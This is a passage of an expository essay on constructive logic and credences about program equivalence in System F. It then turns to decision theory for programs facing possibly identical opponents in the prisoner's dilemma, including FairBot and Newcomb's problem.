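We also have to specify which properties count. If "has fewer than fifty symbols" is one of them, A and B probably differ. The useful properties are those that another program can test. Pistone and Tranchini (2021), in *What's Decidable about (Atomic) Polymorphism*, call two programs contextually equivalent if every surrounding program that returns yes or no gives the same answer for both. For programs from numbers to numbers, this means that they agree on every input. If A and B differ on some n, a surrounding program can detect this by running them on n. If they never differ, no surrounding program can tell them apart, because programs of System F can run each other but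 can't read each other's code. In this sense, A = B is the sentence E.

Weatherson's axioms for constructive credences apply to the new sentences too. They imply that P(φ and ψ) is at least P(φ) + P(ψ) − 1. Since Q(B) and A = B together imply Q(A),

P(A = B) ≤ 1 − P(Q(B)) + P(Q(A)).

For example, let Q be the property of returning 1 on every input up to 10³⁰. B always returns 1, so it certainly has Q. If the referee's credence that A has Q is 0.95, her credence in A = B can be at most 0.95. Every property she considers gives another upper limit, but the axioms don't determine a credence from these limits.

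### A definition that covers itself

We cannot assign credences by starting with the shortest sentences and working upwards, as a truth table does, because of how "or" is defined. "φ or ψ" is a claim about every proposition X, including "φ or ψ" itself and others that are far longer. Logicians call such a definition impredicative.

Actual proofs use the circular case. Pistone and Tranchini give the example of someone who has a proof of "φ or ψ", reasons by cases, and concludes "φ or ψ" in each. The matching program takes a program of type "φ or ψ" and applies it to that same type. According to *Polymorphism and the obstinate circularity of second order logic*, this circularity rules out any purely combinatorial proof that one can remove the detours from second-order proofs. Girard's proof needed a series of increasingly complex predicates, which no single formula of second-order arithmetic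 covers.

These theorems are about proofs. The claim that the circularity also prevents people from having credences is an interpretation, and only partly right. The circularity prevents people from calculating credences from the bottom up, but they can still assign credences to all sentences at once. For example, Hutter and colleagues built a prior for a higher-order logic with equally circular quantifiers by giving weights to whole models.

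One can also remove the circularity by letting a program be applied to a type only if that type is a variable. In the resulting system, atomic System F, a suitably chosen reading of "or" still works for ordinary propositional logic. A constructive "S or T" should have a proof only if S or T does, and this holds in full System F. But Pistone and Tranchini report that in atomic System F, some sentence "S or T" has a proof although neither S nor T has one. Atomic System F doesn't make proofs easier to find either, since no algorithm can decide which of its types have programs.

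### Undecidable without any arithmetic

In classical logic, "for every proposition X, φ(X)" holds exactly when φ(true) and φ(false) both hold, so you can check it with a truth table. In constructive logic, checking these two cases isn't enough. For example, "true or not true" and "false or not false" are both theorems, but "for every X, X or not X" isn't.

Martin Löb proved in 1976 that no algorithm can decide which sentences of second-order constructive propositional logic are theorems. According to Zdanowski, Dov Gabbay had published a proof for a slightly stronger logic in 1974, and S. K. Sobolev corrected it in 1977 and extended it to a range of logics, including one in which only atomic propositions may replace a quantified X. Arithmetic is undecidable because it can describe runs of programs, but these logics don't contain any numbers.

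Pistone and Tranchini outline a later proof for System F:

1. Start with a small part of first-order constructive logic that is already undecidable. Its sentences concern individuals and relations between pairs of them.
2. Represent each individual by a propositional variable. Represent "a stands in relation p to b" by a type built from the variables for a and b and three further variables reserved for p.
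3. Turn "for every individual" into "for every proposition X", with added premises that mark X as standing for an individual.
4. A set of first-order assumptions then leads to a contradiction exactly when a certain type has a program. An algorithm that could decide which types have programs would therefore decide the first-order question too.

The difficulty comes from using universal sentences as premises. *Eigenvariables, bracketing and the decidability of positive minimal predicate logic* (2023) shows that the question is decidable for types whose quantifiers are all in positive positions. Roughly, a proof for such a type has to establish universal sentences but never has to apply one to a particular proposition.

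If the referee wants to be certain of every theorem of the pure logic and of nothing else, no program can compute her credence. With such a program, she could search for a proof of any sentence φ while computing increasingly precise estimates of P(φ). Eventually she would either find a proof or learn that P(φ) is below 1. She could therefore decide whether any sentence is a theorem, which Löb showed no algorithm can do.

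The argument excludes only the combination. Credences that meet either half of the demand exist:

- A program can evaluate each sentence by truth tables and give it 1 or 0. This satisfies Weatherson's axioms and gives every theorem 1, but it also gives 1 to "for every X, X or not X".
- For every sentence that isn't a theorem, one can choose a structure of knowledge states in which it fails at the root. If the referee spreads positive weights over these structures, as Hutter and colleagues did over models, she is certain only of theorems. But no program can calculate the result.

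She can have both if there are no quantifiers over propositions. Every non-theorem of ordinary constructive propositional logic fails at the root of some finite tree of states. A program can list these trees, give them weights that add up to 1, and evaluate any sentence at each root.

### The credence in an implication

In classical logic, the credence in an implication follows from two others:

P(φ → ψ) = 1 − P(φ) + P(φ and ψ).

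Constructive logic has no such formula, and a Heyting algebra with three truth values is enough to show why. A Heyting algebra is an ordered collection of truth values with an operation for each connective. In this one, the values are 0 < m < 1. "And" picks the smaller of two values, and "or" picks the larger. The value of φ → ψ is the largest c such that "c and φ" is at most ψ, and "not φ" is φ → 0.

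| X | not X | not not X | X or not X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| m | 0 | 1 | m |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

"Not m" is 0 because 0 is the only value whose "and" with m is 0, so "m or not m" is m. If the quantifier ranges over all three values, a universal sentence gets the smallest value among its instances, so "for every X, X or not X" has the value m.

The referee's sentence "E or not E", to which she gave credence 0.7, behaves like m, and its double negation is a theorem. So let P(0) = 0, P(m) = 0.7 and P(1) = 1. The addition axiom holds because the "or" and the "and" of two values are the same two values. She then has credence 0.7 in m, 0 in "not m" and 1 in "not not m". Her credence in "every proposition is true or false" is also 0.7. Any other value of P(m) between 0 and 1 would satisfy the axioms too.

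Someone who uses classical logic and has credence 0.7 in φ must have credence 0.3 in "not φ". The referee likewise has credence 0.7 in m and credence 0 in "m and falsity", but her credence in "m implies falsity" is 0. The addition axiom therefore doesn't determine the credence in an implication from the credences in its parts.

In terms of knowledge states, the example has a root with weight 0.3, where m is still open, and one later state with weight 0.7, where m is established. An implication holds at a state if every state from there on that establishes the premise also establishes the conclusion. The total weights of the states where φ and ψ hold don't show which states come after which.

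Constructive logic does not fix the credence of "Every proposition is true or false", even though the sentence contains no names or empirical terms. A third answer comes from Zdanowski's paper. Let the propositions be the open subsets of the number line, and let "not X" be the largest open set that doesn't overlap X. If X is the set of numbers above 0, "not X" is the set of numbers below 0, so "X or not X" misses 0. Moving the boundary to any other point makes "X or not X" miss that point instead, so the universal sentence is true nowhere.

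| Values that propositions can take | Credence in "every proposition is true or false" |
|---|---|
| true and false | 1 |
| 0, m and 1 | 0.7, or any other number |
| open subsets of the line | 0 |

So a constructive reasoner can consistently deny that every proposition is true or false, even though she can't deny it of any particular proposition.

Zdanowski proves that an algorithm can decide which sentences are true of the open subsets of the line. The algorithm translates them into a theory of the infinite binary tree that Michael Rabin had shown to be decidable. Every sentence without free variables is true either everywhere or nowhere on the line, so assigning 1 to the true ones and 0 to the rest gives a computable credence, but the decision method for Rabin's theory is extremely slow. The referee would also be certain of the denial in the last row, which is false in classical logic and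 unprovable in constructive logic.

### Reynolds's theorem

A Heyting algebra records whether a sentence is true but not which programs prove it. Someone who wants to distribute credence over the proofs of a sentence, as Sennesh did, needs a model of the programs. The obvious candidate treats each type as an ordinary set, its programs as elements of that set, and S → T as the set of all functions from S to T.

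This works for languages without quantified types. In System F, the most naive version fails on size alone, as *The Semantics of Second-Order Lambda Calculus* (1990) notes, because an element of ∀X T would have to pick something for every set X. Reynolds had hoped that some less obvious reading of ∀ would help. Reynolds (1984), in *Polymorphism is not set-theoretic*, proved that none does. Pitts, in *Non-trivial Power Types can't be Subtypes of Polymorphic Types*, presents a clearer version of the proof, due largely to Gordon Plotkin:

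1. Let 2 be a set with two elements. A function from X to 2 picks out a subset of X. So each element of T(X) = (X → 2) → 2 is a set of subsets of X.
2. System F has a type W = ∀X ((T(X) → X) → X), together with a function from T(W) to W. Whenever a set K has a function from T(K) to K, there is a function from W to K that fits the other two.
3. Among ordinary sets, one can cut W down to a set I for which the fitting function is always unique. A general theorem then says that the function from T(I) to I is a one-to-one correspondence.
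4. I therefore has exactly as many elements as there are sets of subsets of I. But by Cantor's theorem, the subsets alone already outnumber the elements.

This rules out models that use all sets as types. John Mitchell asked whether a smaller selection of sets could work if it kept all the functions between them. Pitts shows that it can, but only if every set in the selection has at most one element.

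Pitts also found a constructive solution in *Polymorphism is Set Theoretic, Constructively*. A topos is a mathematical universe that behaves much like the world of sets, but its logic need only be constructive. Pitts proved that every System F model of a standard kind fits inside some topos. There, function types contain all the functions of that universe, quantified types have their ordinary meaning, and the types gain no new programs.

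However, Pitts (1988) proves in *Extending Reynolds* that the types never make up a whole topos, except in a trivial case, because Cantor's argument doesn't need the law that every proposition is true or false. According to Robinson and Rosolini (1990), in *Polymorphism, set theory, and call-by-value*, even switching to constructive logic no longer avoids the problem if programs may also run forever and function types must contain all partial functions. *A Type-Theoretic Version of Reynold's Result on the Non-Existence of Set-Models* (1989) turns Reynolds's argument into a paradox for languages in which the collection of all types is itself a type.

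None of these results limits credences in sentences. Coquand, Gunter and Winskel (1989), in *Domain Theoretic Models of Polymorphism*, point out that System F has a trivial model in which every type is either empty or a single point. If the point stands for "true" and the empty set for "false", the model is enough to prove the logic consistent. But using it amounts to evaluating sentences by truth tables, so it also makes "for every X, X or not X" true, which has no constructive proof. The structures of knowledge states avoid this mistake. They also don't distinguish one proof of a sentence from another, so Reynolds's theorem, which matters only when a type has to contain two different programs, doesn't affect them. Credences in sentences can therefore rest on these structures.

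But comparing A with B needs such a type. In the trivial model 0 and 1 are the same element, so any two programs of the same type are equal. *Empty Types in Polymorphic Lambda Calculus* (Meyer, Mitchell and colleagues, 1987) shows that the type of yes-or-no answers has exactly two elements only if the type ∀X X is empty. Coquand and colleagues built a richer model in which every type, including ∀X X, contains an element for "no result", so the type of yes-or-no answers doesn't have exactly two elements. A credence spread over the elements of this model would have to cover answers that no program of System F returns. The referee can avoid the problem by spreading her credence over the programs themselves, since they form an ordinary list.

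### Probabilities over functions

Someone who doesn't have a program's code might instead want a probability distribution over all the functions it might compute. *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (Heunen, Kammar and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of fitting a line to five noisy observations. A program draws a random slope and intercept, which makes the line a random function, and then conditions on the data.

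Standard probability theory assigns probabilities only to certain sets, called events. A function is measurable if, for every event among its outputs, the inputs that produce those outputs also form an event. Robert Aumann proved in 1961 that no matter which sets of measurable functions from real numbers to real numbers count as events, the operation that takes f and r and returns f(r) isn't measurable. The framework therefore has no satisfactory space of functions, and a statement like "this random function is positive at this random point" may have no probability.

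Any event about pairs (f, r) can be built from countably many simple events in some number of stages, which may be infinite. If evaluation were measurable, that same number of stages would be enough to build every standard event on the number line from a single countable list. But no single number of stages is enough for all of them.

The obstacle doesn't affect A and B. A function from natural numbers to natural numbers is a list of outputs, and events such as "the output on input 5 is 1" make evaluation measurable. The obstacle returns for functions that take such lists as inputs. System F has many programs that compute functions of this kind, but the programs can still be put in a list. Aumann's theorem therefore applies to distributions over all measurable functions, not to those over programs alone.

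Heunen and colleagues get round it with quasi-Borel spaces. Instead of choosing the events on a set X, one chooses which functions from the real numbers to X count as random elements of X. There are three conditions:

- every constant function counts;
- a function that counts still does if one first applies a measurable function to its input;
- one may divide the real line into countably many standard events and use a different admissible function on each.

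A probability measure on X consists of one of these functions and an ordinary probability measure on the real line. A random function from X to Y is admissible if its value at x depends admissibly on the random number and x jointly. This definition avoids the problem with evaluation.

In *Quasi-Measurable Spaces*, Forré (2021) finds quasi-Borel spaces inconvenient for conditional probabilities, because the events they give rise to are hard to control. His variant uses a sample space with more events, and he proves the theorem that splits a joint distribution into marginal and conditional parts. His spaces also model a type theory with constructive first-order logic, in which a program can draw a random length and then a random sequence of that length.

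Neither construction supplies System F's quantifier over types. For quasi-Borel spaces, Reynolds's argument shows that their own function spaces can't support it. There is a two-element quasi-Borel space into which every function is admissible. Using this space as the set 2 in the argument gives the same contradiction by Cantor's theorem.

### Every program halts, but equality is still undecidable

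Every program of System F halts, so the referee can settle A(n) = B(n) for any single n by running both programs. This may take a very long time, because System F can compute functions that grow faster than the Ackermann function. Second-order arithmetic can prove that each individual program halts, but if it is consistent, it can't prove that they all do. So someone who reasons within second-order arithmetic need not have credence 1 even in the claim that every program of System F halts.

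Agreement on every input remains undecidable. The earlier proof for programs that always halt used one that runs M for n steps and reports whether M has stopped. That takes only a loop of fixed length, so System F contains this program too. Pistone and Tranchini compare several languages:

| Question | No quantified types | Atomic System F | System F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this type have a program? | decidable | undecidable | undecidable |
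| Do two programs on numbers always agree? | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| Are two programs of any one type contextually equivalent? | decidable | undecidable | undecidable |

Atomic System F does better on numbers only because it can compute so little. Agreement becomes undecidable as soon as a language has functions that grow faster than polynomials. The atomic system loses this advantage in the bottom row because its programs on other types already have too many properties to check.

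### Translating the problem or putting probability into the logic

The referee could translate each of her constructive sentences φ into the classical sentence "the type φ has a program". This is an ordinary sentence of arithmetic, so a logical inductor can price it. If the background theory includes the fact that "φ or ψ" has a program only if φ or ψ has one, coherent credences in the translated sentences obey all of Weatherson's axioms. But these are credences that a proof exists, like those of the classical bettor who posted the same prices as the referee, and they don't determine how probable φ itself is.

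Alternatively, she could describe the knowledge states in classical logic and adopt a prior over their possible arrangements. Every implication then gets a definite credence, but that credence depends on her choice of prior, which the axioms don't justify. The valid sentences also depend on which sets of states count as propositions. Zdanowski cites a theorem by Philip Kremer that if every set counts, provided that a proposition once established stays established, the valid sentences are as complex as those of full classical second-order logic, which no proof system can capture. If only a suitably limited collection counts, as in Henkin's semantics, the valid sentences are exactly the theorems. The referee can then give weights to whole structures, but she can't compute credences that equal 1 only for theorems.

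Probabilistic type theories leave out the features that make second-order constructive logic harder. *A Type Theory for Probabilistic and Bayesian Reasoning* has types for pairs and alternatives, but no function types and no quantifier over types, so the referee couldn't state the System F definition of "or" in it. The theory's predicates take values between 0 and 1, and negating a predicate twice gives back the original.

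Other logics add quantifiers that measure probability. Antonelli, in *Two Remarks on Counting Propositional Logic*, treats propositional letters as tosses of a fair coin. A counting quantifier turns φ into the claim that φ is true with at least a given probability, such as 1/4 for "both of the first two tosses land heads". Such a quantifier could express "A and B agree on at least 99% of inputs" for the engineer's 64-bit circuits. Every probability in this logic is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2, so the logic can only approximate a coin that lands heads a third of the time.

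*Curry and Howard Meet Borel* (2022) gives a constructive version, in which proofs correspond to programs that toss coins. It extends constructive propositional logic but has no quantifiers over propositions. Antonelli says that a version of arithmetic with measure quantifiers can express facts about random walks that Peano arithmetic can't. *On Counting Propositional Logic* (2021) describes several questions about adding such quantifiers to arithmetic as open.

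In these logics the probability is part of the sentence and is taken over random bits. The Goldbach programs use no random bits, so "A and B agree everywhere with probability at least 0.6" is true exactly when they agree everywhere. It is equivalent to E, and the referee is as uncertain about it as she was about E.

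## A prisoner's dilemma against a program that may match yours

The tester, the engineer and the referee were all outside the programs they judged. Now suppose that you are one of the programs. You are program A, and you are about to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against program B. Both programs receive the same input x, a description of the game. Each returns 1 to cooperate or 0 to defect. Your points depend on both moves:

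| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| You defect | 3 | 1 |

B is scored the same way. Each program gains a point by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. You can't communicate with B or run it before you choose. You have credence s that A(x) = B(x), which here means that you and B make the same move. How high must s be before you should cooperate?

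### Your move as evidence

Evidential decision theory values an act by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability given that you perform the act, then adding the products. Suppose B matches you with probability s whichever move you make. Cooperating then has an expected value of 2s, and defecting has one of s + 3(1 − s), or 3 − 2s. Cooperating is better when s exceeds 3/4. At s = 0.9, cooperating is worth 1.8 points and defecting 1.2.

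The probability of a match may also depend on your move. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, allows for this in a version of the game with money. Each of two prisoners may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand. Let r be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. You have one credence that the prisoners act alike given that you take the thousand, and another that they act alike given that you leave it. Leaving it has the higher conditional expected value exactly when the average of these two credences exceeds (1 + r)/2. If value is proportional to money, the threshold is 0.5005, so a slight resemblance between you and your partner is enough. In the game against B, defecting adds 1 point to your score and B's cooperation adds 2, so r is 1/2 and the threshold is again 3/4.

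Lewis's formula assumes that defecting gains the same amount whatever the other player does. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, has an example in which the gain varies. Two prisoners get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets eight years. If you are 80% confident that your partner will do as you do, your expected sentence is 2.4 years if you stay silent and 4 if you confess. Staying silent gives the shorter expected sentence whenever your confidence is above 2/3.

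### Holding B's move fixed

Many philosophers object that this calculation treats signs of a good result as if they caused it. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. In the textbook's version, smoking has a value of 1 and cancer has a value of −10. Your credence that you will get cancer is 0.8 given that you smoke and 0.2 given that you don't. The conditional expected value is −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining. According to evidential decision theory, you should therefore abstain, even though abstaining can't remove the gene.

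Causal decision theory counts only what an act would cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a version that Lewis published in 1981. A dependency hypothesis is a maximally specific proposition about how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on your present acts. The expected value of an act a is

EU(a) = Σ P(K) × (value of a if K is true),

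where the sum runs over all the dependency hypotheses K. In the game against B there are four:

| Dependency hypothesis | Points if you cooperate | Points if you defect |
|---|---|---|
| B cooperates whatever you do | 2 | 3 |
| B defects whatever you do | 0 | 1 |
| B does what you do | 2 | 1 |
| B does the opposite of what you do | 0 | 3 |

If the programs run on separate machines with no link between them, only the hypotheses in the top two rows are possible. Let q be your credence that B cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 2q, and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. Defecting is therefore worth 1 point more whatever q is, and s doesn't appear in the calculation. Lewis accepts this result and thinks it rational to defect however alike the two players are, even if you are certain that they will act alike.

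One can also define causal decision theory with a causal graph, as *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) does. The graph's nodes are variables, and its arrows show the directions in which causes can act. To evaluate an act, you intervene on the node for your action, which means setting it to the value you are considering and updating only the variables downstream of it.

For example, suppose a factory builds its programs from one of two templates and adds small random variations to each copy. Programs from the friendly template cooperate 95% of the time, and programs from the hostile one 5% of the time. You know that you and B come from the same template, and you give each template probability 1/2. The graph has an arrow from the template to your move and another to B's. Whichever move you make, B matches it with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Under evidential decision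 theory, cooperating therefore has an expected payoff of 1.81 and defecting 1.19. Intervening on your move doesn't change the template, so the probability that B cooperates stays at 0.5. Under causal decision theory, cooperating therefore has an expected payoff of 1 and defecting 2.

The two theories agree once you know the template. If it is the friendly one, B cooperates with probability 0.95 whatever you do, so it matches you with probability 0.95 given that you cooperate and 0.05 given that you defect. The average is 0.5, which is below 3/4, so defecting is also the right choice under evidential decision theory. Ellery Eells argued that something similar happens whenever an agent knows the beliefs and desires that cause its choice. Philosophers call this the tickle defence of evidential decision theory, because it assumes that the common cause produces something you can notice in yourself,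 like a tickle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, critics reply that some agents lack this self-knowledge.

The defence doesn't help if B is an exact copy of you with no random variations. As long as you are unsure of your own move, you are equally unsure of B's, and the two moves are certain to match. Suppose a friend has already run B and knows its move. She would advise you to defect whichever move it is, because defecting would gain you a point. You know her advice without asking, so it seems you should follow it. The textbook uses a similar argument for a related problem. But if both copies reason this way, they get 1 point each instead of 2. Leslie (1991) says that you "quasi-cause" what your exact double does. He grants that this isn't true causation, but thinks it guarantees just as well that things get done.

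### Matching and dependence

So far, "B matches you" has stood for several different credences:

- the credence that your move and B's will match;
- the credence that they match given that you cooperate, and the credence that they match given that you defect;
- the credence that B would match you if you cooperated, and the credence that it would if you defected.

Suppose that B always defects and you are 90% sure that you will defect too. Your credence in a match is 0.9, well above 3/4. But if you cooperate, B certainly won't match you, and you get 0 points instead of 1. Evidential decision theory gets this right because it uses the conditional credences, which are 0 if you cooperate and 1 if you defect. Their average is 0.5, which is below 3/4. The plain credence in a match weights them by how probable you think each move is, and it comes to 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 only because you expect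 to defect.

The next table compares this opponent with two others. In the last two columns, the first number is for cooperating and the second for defecting. "Would match" has its causal meaning.

| Opponent | Credence in a match | Match given your move | Would match |
|---|---|---|---|
| B always defects | 0.90 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| B comes from the same unknown template | 0.905 | 0.905 and 0.905 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
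| B watches your move and copies it | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Both decision theories use the threshold of 3/4. Evidential decision theory compares it with the average of the two conditional credences, and causal decision theory with the average of the two credences in the last column. If B's move can't respond to yours, B would match exactly one of your two possible moves, so the causal average is 1/2 and causal decision theory recommends defecting. If your credence is c that B will see your move and copy it, and you are sure that B's move is fixed otherwise, the causal average is (1 + c)/2, which exceeds 3/4 when c is above 1/2. A causal decision theorist who thinks it 60% probable that B will see her move and copy it should therefore cooperate.

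Soares and Levinstein defend a third theory, functional decision theory, which counts logical dependence as well as causal dependence. Under this theory, you ask what would happen if your decision algorithm returned a different move, assuming that every copy would return that move too. Against an exact copy, both entries in the last column are then 1, so you should cooperate.

### An alien program that usually agrees with you

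Functional decision theory's recommendation is less clear when the programs have nothing in common. Suppose aliens wrote B on entirely different principles, but B still makes the same move as you in this game with probability 0.9.

Some people find it obvious that you should cooperate. They see this as a problem for functional decision theory because B doesn't run your algorithm or anything like it, so imagining a different output from your algorithm gives no reason to imagine a different output from B. Under the theory, it seems you should defect and expect 1.2 points, when you could have expected 1.8 by cooperating.

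A defender of the theory could reply that the answer depends on what the 0.9 refers to. If it means only that the programs agree on 90% of all possible inputs, it is weak evidence that they agree on input x. You would need to know that the figure holds for inputs like this one, and that B receives the same input as you.

Another reply is that B's inner workings don't matter. Suppose the programs exchange source code and you can verify that B does whatever you do. Then the only possible results are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and you prefer the first. On this view, the theory is called "functional" because it concerns what programs return, not how they compute it. Critics answer that this assumes what is in dispute. Every decision theory evaluates cooperation by what B would do if you cooperated, but the theories differ on what that means. If two unrelated algorithms happen to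 agree, it's hard to see what would make B's move change with yours.

The figure of 0.9 doesn't settle the matter. Imagine two possible records of 100 earlier games, with 90 matches in each:

| | Both cooperated | Both defected | Only you cooperated | Only B cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First record | 0 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Second record | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 |

In the first record, B always defected, so even evidential decision theory gives you no reason to cooperate. In the second, B matched you in 90% of the games whichever move you made. If the programs were unrelated and each tossed a fair coin, the probability of at least 90 matches would be about 1 in 10¹⁷, so there must be some reason for the agreement. Perhaps both programs cooperate when the stakes are low and defect when they are high. In that case, you already know the stakes from the description of this game, so, like a program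 that knows its template, you learn nothing more about B from your own move. But if B analyses your code and returns whatever it expects you to return, your move still tells you about B's, and functional decision theory can also count B's move as depending on yours. Someone who says that you should "definitely" cooperate is assuming a reason of this second kind.

### Measuring dependence between programs

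The alien program is an extreme case. More often, B will share some of your code or use a rough approximation of it. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that exact copies are fully under your "logical control" and that control falls off sharply as programs become less alike, but they leave open how this would work. Soares and Levinstein also concede that no one has a full theory of similarity between algorithms.

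A forum post, *Logical Correlation*, proposes a formula. Each program is a Turing machine, which reads and writes bits on a long tape of cells, one step at a time. Run both programs and line up the two runs at their final steps. Then work backwards, measuring at each step how much the two tapes differ, and add up the differences to get a total S. A discount gives earlier steps less weight. The measure is

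(difference between the outputs) + 1 − e^(−S),

and lower values mean a higher correlation. Suppose that two programs make the same move, that their tapes differ in one cell one step before the end and in two cells the step before that, and that there are no earlier steps. With a discount of 1/2 per step, S is 1/2 + 2/4 = 1, so the measure is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

Programs with the same output always score below 1. If the difference between outputs is the number of bits in which they differ, programs with different outputs score at least 1. A program that runs your code and then flips the answer therefore scores at least 1. The formula treats it as less correlated with you than any program that happens to make the same move as you, even though its move depends completely on yours. The post's author shares the intuition that you have far more control over the flipped program, but accepts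 the result for now.

A commenter asked why the measure should be a distance, since ordinary correlations can be positive, zero or negative. The sign matters in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating earns you 3 points less than defecting if B does the opposite of what you do, but only 1 point less if B always defects. Yet if you also defect, the formula gives an opponent that always defects a score below 1, as though it were partly correlated with you. The formula compares only what the two programs did, not what B would have done if you had moved differently.

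The author has other objections to the formula. It makes two programs look quite different if they are identical except that one moves left on the tape wherever the other moves right, though they should count as very similar. It also ignores which parts of the tape influence which later parts, and one has to run both programs to use it.

A revised formula is meant to measure influence with Shapley values, a game-theoretic way to divide the result of a joint effort among the players. A player's Shapley value is the average difference the player makes by joining, over all possible joining orders. Here the players are the cells of the tape at one step of the run. A cell joins by flipping its bit, and the program then runs to the end. The result is one bit of the output, such as the move in the prisoner's dilemma.

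Suppose two cells both hold 0. Program F cooperates if both cells hold 1, and program G cooperates if the left cell does. If the cells are flipped one at a time, F's move changes only when the second cell flips, whichever cell that is, so each cell has the value 1/2. For G, the left cell has the value 1 and the right cell has the value 0. The average squared difference between the two lists of values is 1/4. The revised formula adds up such differences over the whole run.

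Two programs can have the same values and still behave differently. Let program H cooperate if at least one cell holds 1. At this step, whichever cell flips first changes the move and the other makes no difference, so H has the same values as F, 1/2 for each cell. But if only one cell flips, H cooperates and F defects.

To deal with mirrored programs, the revised formula rearranges the cells of one tape to match the other's values as closely as possible, using the same rearrangement at every step. The author worries that this is too permissive, because it can make dissimilar programs look alike. Allowing only rearrangements that take few swaps would exclude the mirror image, which takes many. Another counterexample is a pair of programs that use nearly the same methods, but one computes the left half of its output first and the other computes the right half first. They should be highly correlated,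 but the formula makes them look quite different.

The author also considers varying the starting tape and measuring the mutual information between the two programs' runs, which is how much you can learn about one run from the other. Estimating this takes many runs. The measure also needs some refinement, because a record of a run includes most of the starting tape. If both programs start from the same tape, their runs will share nearly all of that information even if neither program uses it.

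Other commenters doubted the whole approach. One suggested extracting a causal graph from each program's logic and comparing the graphs, but suspected that even this wouldn't cover agents that base their decisions on inspecting their own code. Another suggested finding the shortest program that turns A's output into B's. In a prisoner's dilemma, each output is a single bit, so that program's length would provide almost no information about how A and B are related.

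Another approach treats dependence as all or nothing, so that the degrees come only from your uncertainty about which program B is. If you think it 60% probable that B runs your algorithm, and are sure that otherwise its move doesn't depend on yours, then c is 0.6 and under functional decision theory you should cooperate. This approach still needs a criterion for when two programs count as running the same algorithm, and if every detail matters, almost no two programs will meet it.

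### Programs that read each other's code

One commenter on *Logical Correlation* argued that programs almost never control each other, and instead coordinate by agreeing to follow the same third program, which the commenter called a contract. Programs can do this if they can read each other's code.

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input. One such program, M, compares the other program's text with its own and cooperates only if they are identical. If both players submit M, they get 2 points each. A player who submits anything else against M makes M defect, and so gets at most 1 point. Neither player can gain by changing programs, and Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. Causal decision theory permits cooperation here because the text you submit causally affects the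 other program's move. A pair of programs that always defect is also an equilibrium.

M is fragile because adding a blank line to one copy makes both copies defect. A later proposal, FairBot, replaces the text comparison with a search for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though it may seem that they would wait for each other forever or give up and defect. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem. As Demski and Garrabrant state it, if a theory can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. In this case, P is the sentence "these two FairBots cooperate with each other".

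1. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves P. Each FairBot then finds a proof that the other cooperates, so it cooperates too. P is therefore true.
2. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning about the two programs, so it proves that a proof of P would make P true.
3. By Löb's theorem, it proves P.
4. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, provided that it searches for long enough, and both cooperate.

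The argument doesn't require the two texts to be the same, so FairBots by different programmers can cooperate:

| Opponent | M | FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| exact copy of itself | cooperates | cooperates |
| copy with a blank line added | defects | cooperates |
| always cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| always defects | defects | defects |
| cooperates, but the proof is too long to find | defects | defects |

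If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it never gets 0 points. But because it relies on proof, it treats a program that is 99% sure to cooperate the same as one that always defects, as the last row shows. Neither M nor FairBot uses credences, so they leave open how to act on a credence in A(x) = B(x).

Now suppose that B is FairBot and you choose your move by causal decision theory while the game is running. FairBot reads your code but can't see your move, so you hold its move fixed and defect. FairBot finds no proof that you will cooperate, so it defects too. A causal decision theorist who instead chooses a program to submit against FairBot should choose one that provably cooperates with it, because that program gets 2 points, while one that applies causal decision theory to each move gets 1. Causal decision theorists say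 something similar about other problems of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to perform an act that is itself irrational.

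## Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs your program

You are program A again, but now you face a predictor instead of an opponent. It offers you an open box that holds $1,000 and a closed box whose contents you can't see. You may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Yesterday the predictor ran a program B on input x, a description of this choice. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if B one-boxed and left the box empty if B two-boxed. The predictor believes that B is equivalent to you, meaning that A and B return the same output on every input. You know all this, but you don't know whether B is equivalent to you.

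Let s be your credence that A and B are equivalent. If they aren't, assume that B's choice has nothing to do with yours.

The physicist William Newcomb invented the original problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Neal (2026) says in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate haven't led to a consensus. He blames this on a failure to think concretely about the problem, including how the predictor works.

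### The causal argument for taking both boxes

By the time you choose, the closed box is already full or empty, and your choice can't change that. If your credence that it is full is q, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Causal decision theory, which counts only an act's effects, therefore recommends two-boxing whatever q and s are. A friend who could see into the closed box would also advise you to two-box, whether it was full or empty.

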